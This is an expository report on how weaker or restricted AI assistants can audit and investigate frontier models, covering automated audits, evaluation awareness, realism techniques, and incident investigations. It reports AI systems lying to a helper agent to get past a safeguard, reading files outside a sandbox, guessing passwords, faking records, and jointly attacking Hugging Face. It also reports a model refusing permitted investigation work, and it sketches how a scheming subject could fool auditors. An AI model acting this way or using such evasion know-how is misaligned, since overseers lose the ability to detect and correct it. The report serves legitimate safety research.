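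Little of the work requires a strong assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples for one test, in which Google's Gemma 3 27B tended to express distress after a long conversation. A weaker model could probably have written them, since the examples only had to be obvious. But someone has to suspect a behavior before the method can test for it, and rough guesses help only if one is close to the actual behavior.

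The assistant also has to choose how many parameters to train and what to compare the subject with. If it trains too few parameters, the model learns nothing, and if it trains too many, every model learns the behavior. The useful range varies by behavior. For example, all five small models were slow to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already had this habit. A single value of *R* is therefore hard to interpret without a similar model that lacks the behavior, or several other behaviors to test on the same model. A lab may have no comparable model for its newest system. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit.

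### What the assistant still has to decide

Reading tools reduce the need for intelligence in one part of an audit, but the assistant still has to decide where to look. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of the model with the hidden motive, a verbalizer for activations near the middle of the network produced text about reward-model biases. Another, for activations two-thirds of the way through, often produced text about particular habits but not the motive that connected them. An assistant that had tried only the later layer would have found odd habits without learning what connected them.

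The wording of the assistant's question also affects the answer. When the same researchers trained oracles to answer questions, simple wording changes shifted scores by up to 10 percent. A question can also suggest its own answer. If the assistant asks whether the subject thinks the user is Russian, a yes may be only a plausible guess, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

In the same study's automated audits, the auditor typically noticed a habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, then applied the verbalizer to the reply and found text about known reward-model biases. The tool did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found, but it helped the auditor connect them to a motive. AuditBench's auditor often failed at this kind of inference even with the right evidence, so a good tool for reading internals could be most valuable to a weak assistant.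 However, the auditor in the verbalizer audits was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than the model it audited. A weaker auditor given the same text might mistake one of the verbalizer's many false details for the motive.

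## Audits and investigations of real frontier systems

Auditors of a newly trained frontier model have no planted behavior to check their answers against. Developers publish the results of these audits in *system cards*, the long reports that accompany new models. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic says that older models did some of the checking and that people also did a good deal of reading.

### Older models as checkers

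Anthropic's main test is an automated behavioral audit. In April 2026, the company ran 2,300 sessions on Claude Mythos Preview from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method. As in Petri, separate models served as auditor and judge, and the judge scored the subject on roughly 30 dimensions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed transcripts during training. It flagged those in which the new model reasoned about how a grader would mark its work, even though the prompt had not mentioned a grader. It flagged most of the long coding sessions from early in training, but only about 5 percent of alignment-related sessions at the end. A weaker model can do this because the evidence is in the new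 model's own words. In one flagged transcript, the new model mentioned a "grader" twice.

The older Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the card's alignment section. Anthropic let it search many internal Slack channels and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out any important concern. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and unusually candid, but objected that the draft barely covered two other incidents and left out some known gaps in the audit. The review checked Anthropic's reporting rather than the new model. Mythos 5 was comparing the draft with what staff had already discussed, so it was unlikely to find a fault that nobody at the company had noticed.

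An older model may also be a fairer judge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which no Claude model since Opus 4.7 had done.

Petri has sometimes used auditors weaker than their subjects. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran 181 scenarios on every subject, including the larger Opus 4.5 and the newer GPT-5.2. The judges were Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so most of the judging was not done by restricted models. The auditors exposed clear faults in some models. Grok 4, for instance, often did things nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best, but the scores alone don't show whether they behaved better or were better at recognizing a test.

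### What people and everyday use added

For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts, and models helped review many more. Reading by hand, the experts found that some training exercises showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, then rewarded it for guessing one or creating new access keys. Anthropic says automated classifiers often can't tell whether an action in such a complicated environment counts as cheating. Its researchers then built a test for this behavior and found that every Claude model they tested guessed passwords in every run.

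Other problems appeared only when people used the model. In one case, a helper agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new helper and falsely told it that the user had written the review and wanted it posted, but another safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic's monitoring found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses.

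An outside partner reported that in one of thousands of test runs, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. The partner then checked its old records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents. It also says its audit has few scenarios with several agents or very long tasks. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but that the model's most concerning behaviors emerged only during that use.

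A stronger auditor would not necessarily have caught these problems. A behavior that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations has about an 80 percent chance of never occurring in 2,300 audit sessions. Anthropic considers this an inherent limit of behavioral tests. For rare behaviors, a cheap assistant that runs many sessions may be more useful than a stronger one that runs few, provided the scenarios resemble the situations in which the behavior occurs.

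Testing an older model is a poor substitute for testing the new one. Gray Swan, a security company, trains an automated attacker on earlier Claude models and then runs it on the newest. The attacker hides instructions in material that a coding agent reads, and succeeds if the agent obeys them. A version with more training succeeded in 57 percent of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came after the safeguards had passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the safeguards determined which requests it answered, and those may have been easier to resist. The attacker did succeed directly against Fable 5 and Opus 5.

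### How an audit gives itself away

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and a scheming model would have a strong incentive to do so.

The auditor invents the users, the software tools and every file the subject opens, and must keep them consistent over dozens of turns, so the subject has many chances to notice that it is being audited. For example, the subject might list a folder of five files and then run a search that finds text in a sixth. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examined why Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize audits of a coding agent. The model noticed projects that were too clean, users who behaved unrealistically, artificial pressure, and tool results that contradicted each other. A wide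 capability gap could therefore hurt an audit both because a weaker auditor makes more mistakes and because a stronger subject notices more of them.

Some clues that a model is being tested come from the scenario rather than the auditor's mistakes, so better acting by the auditor can't remove them. To test whether a model would resist being shut down, an auditor has to give it a chance to resist, and such chances are rare in ordinary work. Sonnet 4.5 was suspicious even of real conversations, especially harmful ones.

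### Stronger subjects are harder to fool

Kissane and colleagues measured how convincing an audit is by its *realism win rate*. A judge model compares an audit transcript with a real one and chooses the one that looks more real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it chooses the audit, so a judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about 50 percent of the time.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, the model being audited is also the judge asked to identify the audit. Claude Opus 4.7 audited three models. The win rate of its ordinary audits, meaning how often the subject failed to identify them, was 66 percent with Haiku 4.5, 12 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent with another copy of Opus 4.7. Haiku did worse than guessing. The auditor was the same throughout, so the difference came from the subjects.

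The auditor's ability made less difference in the one comparison the study allows. The win rate was 10 percent when Sonnet 4.6 audited itself and 12 percent when the stronger Opus 4.7 audited it. Kissane and colleagues tried a wider range of auditors on routine coding tasks and found that Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the much smaller Haiku 4.5 in every condition. Using a slightly weaker auditor may therefore reduce realism only a little, while using a much weaker one may reduce it more.

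How openly a subject voices suspicion of being tested is a poor guide to what it has noticed. In the audits by Opus 4.7, a judge scored this openness from 0 to 100. The averages were 24 for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 19 for Opus, and they bore no relation to how well each could spot an audit. GPT-5.5 almost never voiced suspicion, yet it identified Sonnet 4.6's audits 99 percent of the time when asked to compare. Spotting an audit when asked does not prove that a model was thinking about it during the test, so the true level of awareness probably lies between these two measures.

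Examining a model's internals can narrow that range. Anthropic's white-box analysis of Mythos Preview suggested that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral audit, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. A restricted auditor that saw only the replies would have missed many of these cases.

Factors other than capability also affect how often a model voices suspicion. In the Petri 2.0 tests, Gemini 3 Pro did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models.

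### Filters and real materials

Petri 2.0 tries to fix the auditor's mistakes with a *realism filter*. A second model checks each message before it reaches the subject and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also added more background to the auditor's instructions so that the auditor would have less to invent. On Claude models, the median reduction in voiced suspicion was 37.2 percent with the filter alone, 21.7 percent with the new instructions alone, and 47.3 percent with both.

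More realistic audits can also miss bad behavior. After the changes, several subjects took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read transcripts to find out why and found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later and were surrounded by routine material, so some subjects didn't notice them. A lower score could therefore mean that a subject had overlooked the opportunity rather than behaved better.

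A weak auditor can also use realistic material. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In tests of whether Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on an impossible programming task, the library raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and subject in these tests, but the library also helped when Haiku 4.5 was the auditor. The subject's cheating rate did not change significantly.

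The library helped much less with a test of resistance to shutdown. Adding real materials to the original scenario left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3 percent. The researchers also failed to make invented users more convincing in tests for flattery, even after giving the auditor many real messages to learn from. Real materials seem to help most when the model being tested spends its time reading files.

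Another technique, DISH, runs the subject inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, which supplies the real system prompt and tools. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' results. DISH raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other subjects were one or two points and not statistically significant. Still, a lab can supply real programs and files without needing a capable auditor or having to trust the subject.

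### Asking the subject for advice

*Critique refinement*, from the same September 2026 study as DISH, relies heavily on the subject to make the audit realistic. Before the auditor sends a message or a tool result, a separate copy of the subject reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiments, the auditor wrote four drafts at each turn, revised each one twice, and sent the winner of a knockout contest between them. The copy under audit never saw the drafts or the advice.

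Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor for all the results in this table, which gives realism win rates.

| Subject | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The rate rose about threefold or more for three of the four subjects, including Opus 4.8, which is clearly stronger than the auditor. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the audit more than 90 percent of the time. With Opus 4.7 as auditor and 11 rounds of advice, the rate reached 83 percent for Haiku 4.5, 35 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 11 percent for Opus 4.7. Only Haiku passed 50 percent, and it had already done so without advice.

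Making the audit scenarios more realistic, with less blatant and more gradual problems, changed what the auditor found. Sonnet 4.6 more often helped with harmful requests buried in routine work, sometimes after its own reasoning had identified the problem. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it had not done. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behavior fell, because much of its earlier score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, that the realistic scenarios rarely provoked. Ordinary audits had therefore missed some bad behavior in the Claude models and may have exaggerated GPT-5.5's.

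Advice at every turn is expensive. For a similar budget, the researchers let the ordinary auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30, rewinding to try different approaches. The worst branch of these longer audits usually contained more concerning behavior than an audit with critique refinement, but it was much less realistic. The researchers recommend longer audits for current models, which rarely seem to behave well just because they recognize a test, but realism would matter more if a lab suspected its model of doing this.

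### Trusting the subject's advice

A weaker auditor gains some of the subject's ability by taking its advice, but the lab then has to trust that advice. Even an adviser that seems honest can spoil a test. GPT-5.5's suggestions often steered the auditor away from what the audit was supposed to examine. A judge's rating of how well the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific goal of the test in about 9 percent of its critiques, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. In a small trial, the audits followed their instructions more closely when Opus 4.8 gave the advice.

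A scheming subject could do the same thing deliberately, softening each scenario until it no longer offered a real temptation. It might also suggest an odd phrase that another copy would recognize as a sign of a test. The auditor would see every suggestion, but if it were much weaker than the subject, it might not understand the purpose. The researchers saw no sign of such collusion, but they did not test for it. They expect people could detect it in current and near-future models.

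The win rate depends on the subject's own judgments. If the subject deliberately misidentified audits as real use, the win rate would rise and the lab would think its tests had become convincing. A trusted weak model could give the advice and do the scoring instead, but Haiku 4.5 chose the audit over the real transcript in two-thirds of the ordinary pairs, so it would probably approve many audits that a stronger subject would recognize.

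### Reading the records of a real incident

Investigators don't have to disguise a test when they study what a model has already done. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and Greenblatt worked with two METR staff members.

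METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 of free credits. About 95 percent of the agents in the incident under investigation ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on Sol. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, considered the analysis agents about as capable as the agents they studied, so this was not a test of a weaker assistant.

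The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

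This work was hard to check because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it difficult to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat.

Some of the difficulty came from missing data rather than from the assistant. The investigators received a much fuller set of transcripts from OpenAI on their third visit. They learned only then that one agent had organized much of the work and that others had faked parts of their own records. They found faked entries in about 7 percent of transcripts. The faked entries were all small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable agent might have falsified its record in ways that no transcript reader,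 weak or strong, could detect.

METR also could not rule out that Sol had misled them, since other copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. A trusted weaker model would have reduced this worry but probably made more mistakes, and METR did not try one. Greenblatt believes that AI agents' ability to pursue large misaligned projects is growing faster than AI's usefulness to investigators. This is one researcher's judgment after one incident, but if he is right, a lab that limited its investigating assistant would fall behind even faster.

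### Twelve models investigate the same logs

MessageBoardAuditBench (September 2026) measures how well AI models do this kind of work. It uses a separate incident in which OpenAI agents set up a message board on an obscure German wiki. Human researchers had already investigated the incident and published their report and data. The benchmark includes 38 of 40 findings taken from that report, because a model could not discover the other two from the logs.

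Twelve models each received the logs with little explanation and wrote a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words without web access. Claude Fable 5.1 graded the reports. Findings that matched the human report made up 70 percent of the score, and the quality of the opening summary made up the rest. Each model had three attempts at each of three time limits (ten minutes, 30 minutes and two hours).

More capable models generally did better, but even the best, Claude Opus 5, scored only 51.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6 percent, the older Opus 4.8 scored 45.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45.4. Extra time often made a bigger difference than a better model. Sol's score rose almost 20 points, from 29 percent with ten minutes to 38.8 with 30 minutes and 48.6 with two hours. Opus 5 scored less than six points higher than Opus 4.8. It would be much easier for a lab to give a restricted assistant more time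 than to make it more capable.

There were exceptions to both trends. GPT-6 Astra is newer than Sol but scored only 38.4 percent, and both Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. Part of Astra's problem was that it left out important findings it had discovered and reported less important ones. When the researchers asked for a 5,000-word report, Astra covered six percentage points more of the findings, twice the next-largest gain. METR had the same complaint about Sol, so general capability doesn't guarantee good judgment about which findings matter.

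The OpenAI models were also less likely than other models to conclude that the agents came from inside an AI company. They still did poorly on this point when the benchmark's creators changed the logs to make the agents look like Anthropic's, and the creators found no significant sign of loyalty to a particular company. Because the OpenAI models shared this weakness, a lab that used several of them to check one another could still have missed the agents' origin.

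The benchmark leaves out much of an audit. The models read website records but could not see the agents' reasoning, question an agent, or test a hypothesis on one. They got no credit for findings the human researchers had missed. It is unclear from the logs how capable the agents on the wiki were, so the scores can't be used to measure how results change with the capability gap between the models and the agents.

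### What safeguards cost an investigator

The benchmark also offers rare evidence on assistants whose developers had restricted them in particular fields. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Opus 5's safeguards switched the work to Opus 4.8 partway through two of the three 30-minute runs and all three two-hour runs, so its score of 51.5 percent reflects the work of both models. Opus 5 might have done better alone, but with only three runs it is hard to say by how much.

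METR had a similar problem at OpenAI. Filters meant to stop cyberattacks initially interfered with the analysis, and the investigators called their access to a version of Sol without those filters "crucial for our work".

Handing the work to a weaker model hurt results much less than refusing it. Opus 4.8 scored 89 percent as high as the Opus 5 runs it had helped with, while Fable 5.1 produced no report. But Fable 5.1 did grade all the other reports on the same incident, and in a check that was not blind, its scores were within 0.1 of the researchers' in 26 of 30 cases. A model whose safeguards prevent it from investigating may therefore still be usable as a grader.

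## Doing the work on smaller models, and what published research has needed

An assistant that is too weak to study a frontier model directly could experiment on smaller models, and the lab could then apply the results to the frontier model. The assistant would be at least as capable as these smaller models, so it could judge their answers and notice when they misbehave. The capability gap would matter only when the lab checks whether a method that worked on the smaller models also works on the frontier model.

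### Why small experiments are cheap

Greenblatt gives an example of why scarce computing power might move much automated research to small models. Suppose an experiment takes 1,000,000 *forward passes* (single runs of a model's network) and the AI researcher needs only 1,000 to set it up. If each pass costs the same for the researcher and the model being studied, nearly all the money goes to the experiment.

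Now suppose the researcher could design an equally useful experiment on a model that is 100 times cheaper to run, but would need ten times as much effort to do it. The total costs are

$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}001{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 10{,}000 + \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100} = 20{,}000$$

The small version costs about one-fiftieth as much. The researcher could spend nearly 1,000 times the original effort on the redesign before the saving disappeared.

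A restricted assistant may also be cheap to run. If each pass cost a hundredth as much as the researcher's in the example, the assistant could spend 1,000,000 passes on the redesign for the same 10,000 units. But this assumes that the small experiment is as useful as the large one, and a weak assistant might never find such an experiment. Greenblatt grants that extra labor will not fully make up for a smaller experiment. He also thinks this approach favors techniques with a principled reason to work on much more powerful models.

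### Ten alignment failures in small models

The study in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was mostly about small models. In the full report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe how AI agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than the models they were trying to fix.

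Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results on a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not train the subject to imitate them or any larger model, so most of their methods trained it on its own answers.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that the method closed:

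$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

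The best methods closed between 26 percent (flattery) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. For deception, the figure was 82 percent. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improved models usually did better in Petri audits too.

These results depended on having several benchmarks. In three separate runs on jailbreaks, the agents could see only one benchmark each. They improved the model on that benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three others. People had chosen and checked the benchmarks, and a restricted assistant would need the same help.

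### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap on average across several runs, compared with 20 percent for the human ideas. But the 85 percent averages only the winners from each run, while the 20 percent averages all six human ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea. The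 researchers do not treat the results as a direct comparison between the agents and people.

Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. This is encouraging for automation, but it is evidence about Opus 4.8, not about weaker researchers. Opus 4.8 is now well behind the frontier, though, so a lab could use it as a restricted assistant.

An even weaker researcher might also do fairly well, because middling methods may be nearly as good as the best ones. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits for two of the failures. On deception, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. This evidence is thin, since it covers only eight methods. Opus 4.8 also found the middling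 methods, so the audits don't show that a weaker model could find them.

### Moving to a larger model

Chen and colleagues tested the methods at a larger scale by training models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. For deception, they went from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. The methods still improved results on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. Four of the ten larger models came from a different developer than the original, so the methods did not depend entirely on one family of models.

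This is good evidence that the methods were not specific to one small model, but much weaker evidence that they would work on a frontier model. If a frontier model had a trillion parameters, reaching that size from 9 billion would take about three more increases of 4.5 times each. Frontier models also differ in that they go through long reinforcement learning, in which they practice tasks and receive rewards, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would persist through it.

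*aiXamine* (2026), a study of safety across model families, suggests that this later training matters more than size. Models built on the same base but trained differently afterward often differed more in safety than models from different families. A small stand-in for a frontier model should therefore share its later training as well as its design. The study also suggests that models below a certain size may be unable to learn complex safety behavior. If so, an assistant that tested only tiny models might discard methods that would work on larger ones.

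There are few documented cases of moving methods from small models to production systems. Wen and colleagues took a method from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4, where it produced no measurable gain. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 went better, but Sonnet 5 experimented directly on Opus 4.8, so its findings didn't have to transfer from a smaller model. Its 65 percent result was also the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit that guided its search, so the true figure may be a little lower.

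Sonnet's success also shows how a lesson from small models can mislead. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In the small-model experiments on flattery, agents limited to ordinary training on examples closed at most 6 percent of the gap, compared with 26 percent for agents that could use any method. A lab that relied on that result might have expected Sonnet to fail. The two tests differ in many other ways, including the failures they cover, so the contrast is only a reason for caution in applying small-model results to larger models.

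Working directly on larger models is possible but takes much more computation. Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents eight graphics processors each and a week to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. If the processors were always busy, each of the 341 submissions took an average of about 47 processor-hours, compared with half an hour of training for a method in the main study. The best permitted method closed about 22 percent of the gap across ten failures at once. Another closed 48 percent, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests.

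### Carrying over what is inside the model

Instead of a training method, a lab could also transfer something found inside a small model to a larger one. Another paper called *Position* (2025), by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the company Martian, describes experiments with *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to encourage or suppress a behavior. In one experiment, a vector from a model with half a billion parameters suppressed a planted backdoor. The researchers translated the vector for two models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from about 100 percent to below 5 percent. Another group moved vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

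Upadhyay and colleagues want the law to require labs to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models. An analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent of the frontier model's parameters and be trained on the same data, then on the frontier model's outputs. They estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost less than $100,000. A lab could build one for its restricted assistant without any law. However, their claim that findings from small models transfer reliably to frontier models goes well beyond what these experiments show. An analog trained on a scheming model's outputs might also pick up some of its faults, which would help the assistant study them but make the analog a poor trusted baseline.

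### Failures that small models do not show

The assistant cannot use a small model to work on a fault that the model does not have. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the small model scored below 0.9 out of 1 before training, so that there was something to improve. This was sensible, but it excluded any failure that appears only in more capable models.

Evaluation awareness is probably one of these. Chen and colleagues had a judge rate how openly their 32- and 72-billion-parameter models recognized that they were being tested. On a scale where 1 means no sign, the averages were 1.000 and 1.002. Anthropic's white-box analysis suggested that Mythos Preview often suspected it was being tested without saying so. The two measures are not equivalent, but an assistant trying to reduce evaluation awareness would have almost none to study in the older models.

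Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which small models cannot do well. These failures are also slow to study, because each test takes days instead of minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation from those of earlier ones, though that model might still miss a kind of failure that no earlier generation had shown.

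### The dispute over frontier access

Leading AI companies have long argued that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls this a major reason for the company's existence and gives four main arguments:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, and another is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself to follow written principles.
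- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence.

Anthropic acknowledges a trade-off, because safety research on frontier models could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Sam Bowman of Anthropic later wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology.

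In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to a draft of Altman's essay. He agrees that safety and capabilities are often connected, but argues that capabilities were already far ahead. If progress on capabilities had stopped then, he says, many years of alignment work would have remained, such as making models more transparent and interpreting their internals.

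The two sides are partly answering different questions. Soares could be right that much useful work needs no frontier model, even if Anthropic is right that some of the most important work does. The companies have a commercial interest in their answer because they sell frontier models, though this does not make their arguments wrong.

Most of Anthropic's arguments are about the model being studied rather than the model doing the research. A lab could address the first, third and fourth by letting a restricted assistant run experiments on a frontier model. The second is about methods that need a capable model to run, but in debate, for example, copies of the model being studied can be the debaters. This second argument may also be weaker now. Constitutional AI needed a model that was large by 2023 standards, but models far below today's frontier can probably do the same work.

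### What published research has needed

A 2026 survey tested these claims against 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how much each one's main result depended on frontier models, and was able to rate 477 of them. The table compares all 477 with the 96 that had the most citations per year.

| What the main result needed | All rated work | Most cited |
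|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models below the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but were not essential | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model was essential | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 of the 477 results were rated as dependent on a frontier model. The share was higher among the 96 most cited papers, at 7.3 percent, but that is only seven papers. Highly cited work was also more likely to come from frontier labs, which have better access to new models and attract more attention anyway.

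The differences between fields matter more for a restricted assistant. All 43 theoretical papers fell in the first row of the table, as did 86.5 percent of the 104 papers on interpretability. In 62.5 percent of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks, stronger models helped but were not essential. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems depended on frontier models most often, at 8.9 percent, which makes sense because a lab learns little from testing safeguards against a model too weak to get around them.

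The share of published work that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2025, even as models improved. This fits the idea that many kinds of research need a certain level of capability rather than the newest model, so ordinary models can support more of this research each year.

### How much the survey says about restricted assistants

The ratings are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with five, though every disagreement was by one level on a four-level scale. None of the ten was frontier-dependent, which is likely at a rate of 2.7 percent, so the check gives little evidence about the rarest category. It is more reassuring that rewording the instructions to favor frontier dependence raised its share to only 5 percent in a sample of 100. The line between "helped" and "not needed" was much less stable.

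A more serious problem is that the ratings combine two uses of a strong model. A paper could be in the middle row because it studied misbehavior in frontier models as well as weaker ones, or because it used a strong model to grade answers or write data. Only the second use would be a reason against a restricted assistant. The survey does not separate them, so a lab cannot infer from the 32.9 percent how often a weaker assistant would have been enough.

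The survey also didn't account for what the human researchers contributed. People chose the questions and interpreted the results in most of this work, even when the only model involved was small. A paper that needed no model stronger than GPT-2 may still have needed an excellent scientist. The 64.4 percent figure is therefore good evidence that weak models are often enough as subjects of study, but almost no evidence about whether a weak AI could have done the research.

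Published work is also a biased sample of the research that matters. Researchers outside the labs mostly study the models they can get, and the survey could not include the labs' unpublished research, which probably depends on frontier models most often. Future research may have different needs too. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company looks for methods that become more effective as models become more capable, and a lab that restricted its assistant could lose some of that benefit.

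The survey judged each paper against the best models of its time, so "frontier-dependent" can mean that other researchers would have had to wait a year or two for cheaper models to match them. That delay may be acceptable for a general research finding, but it is a much bigger problem for a lab that has to decide whether its newest model is safe to use.
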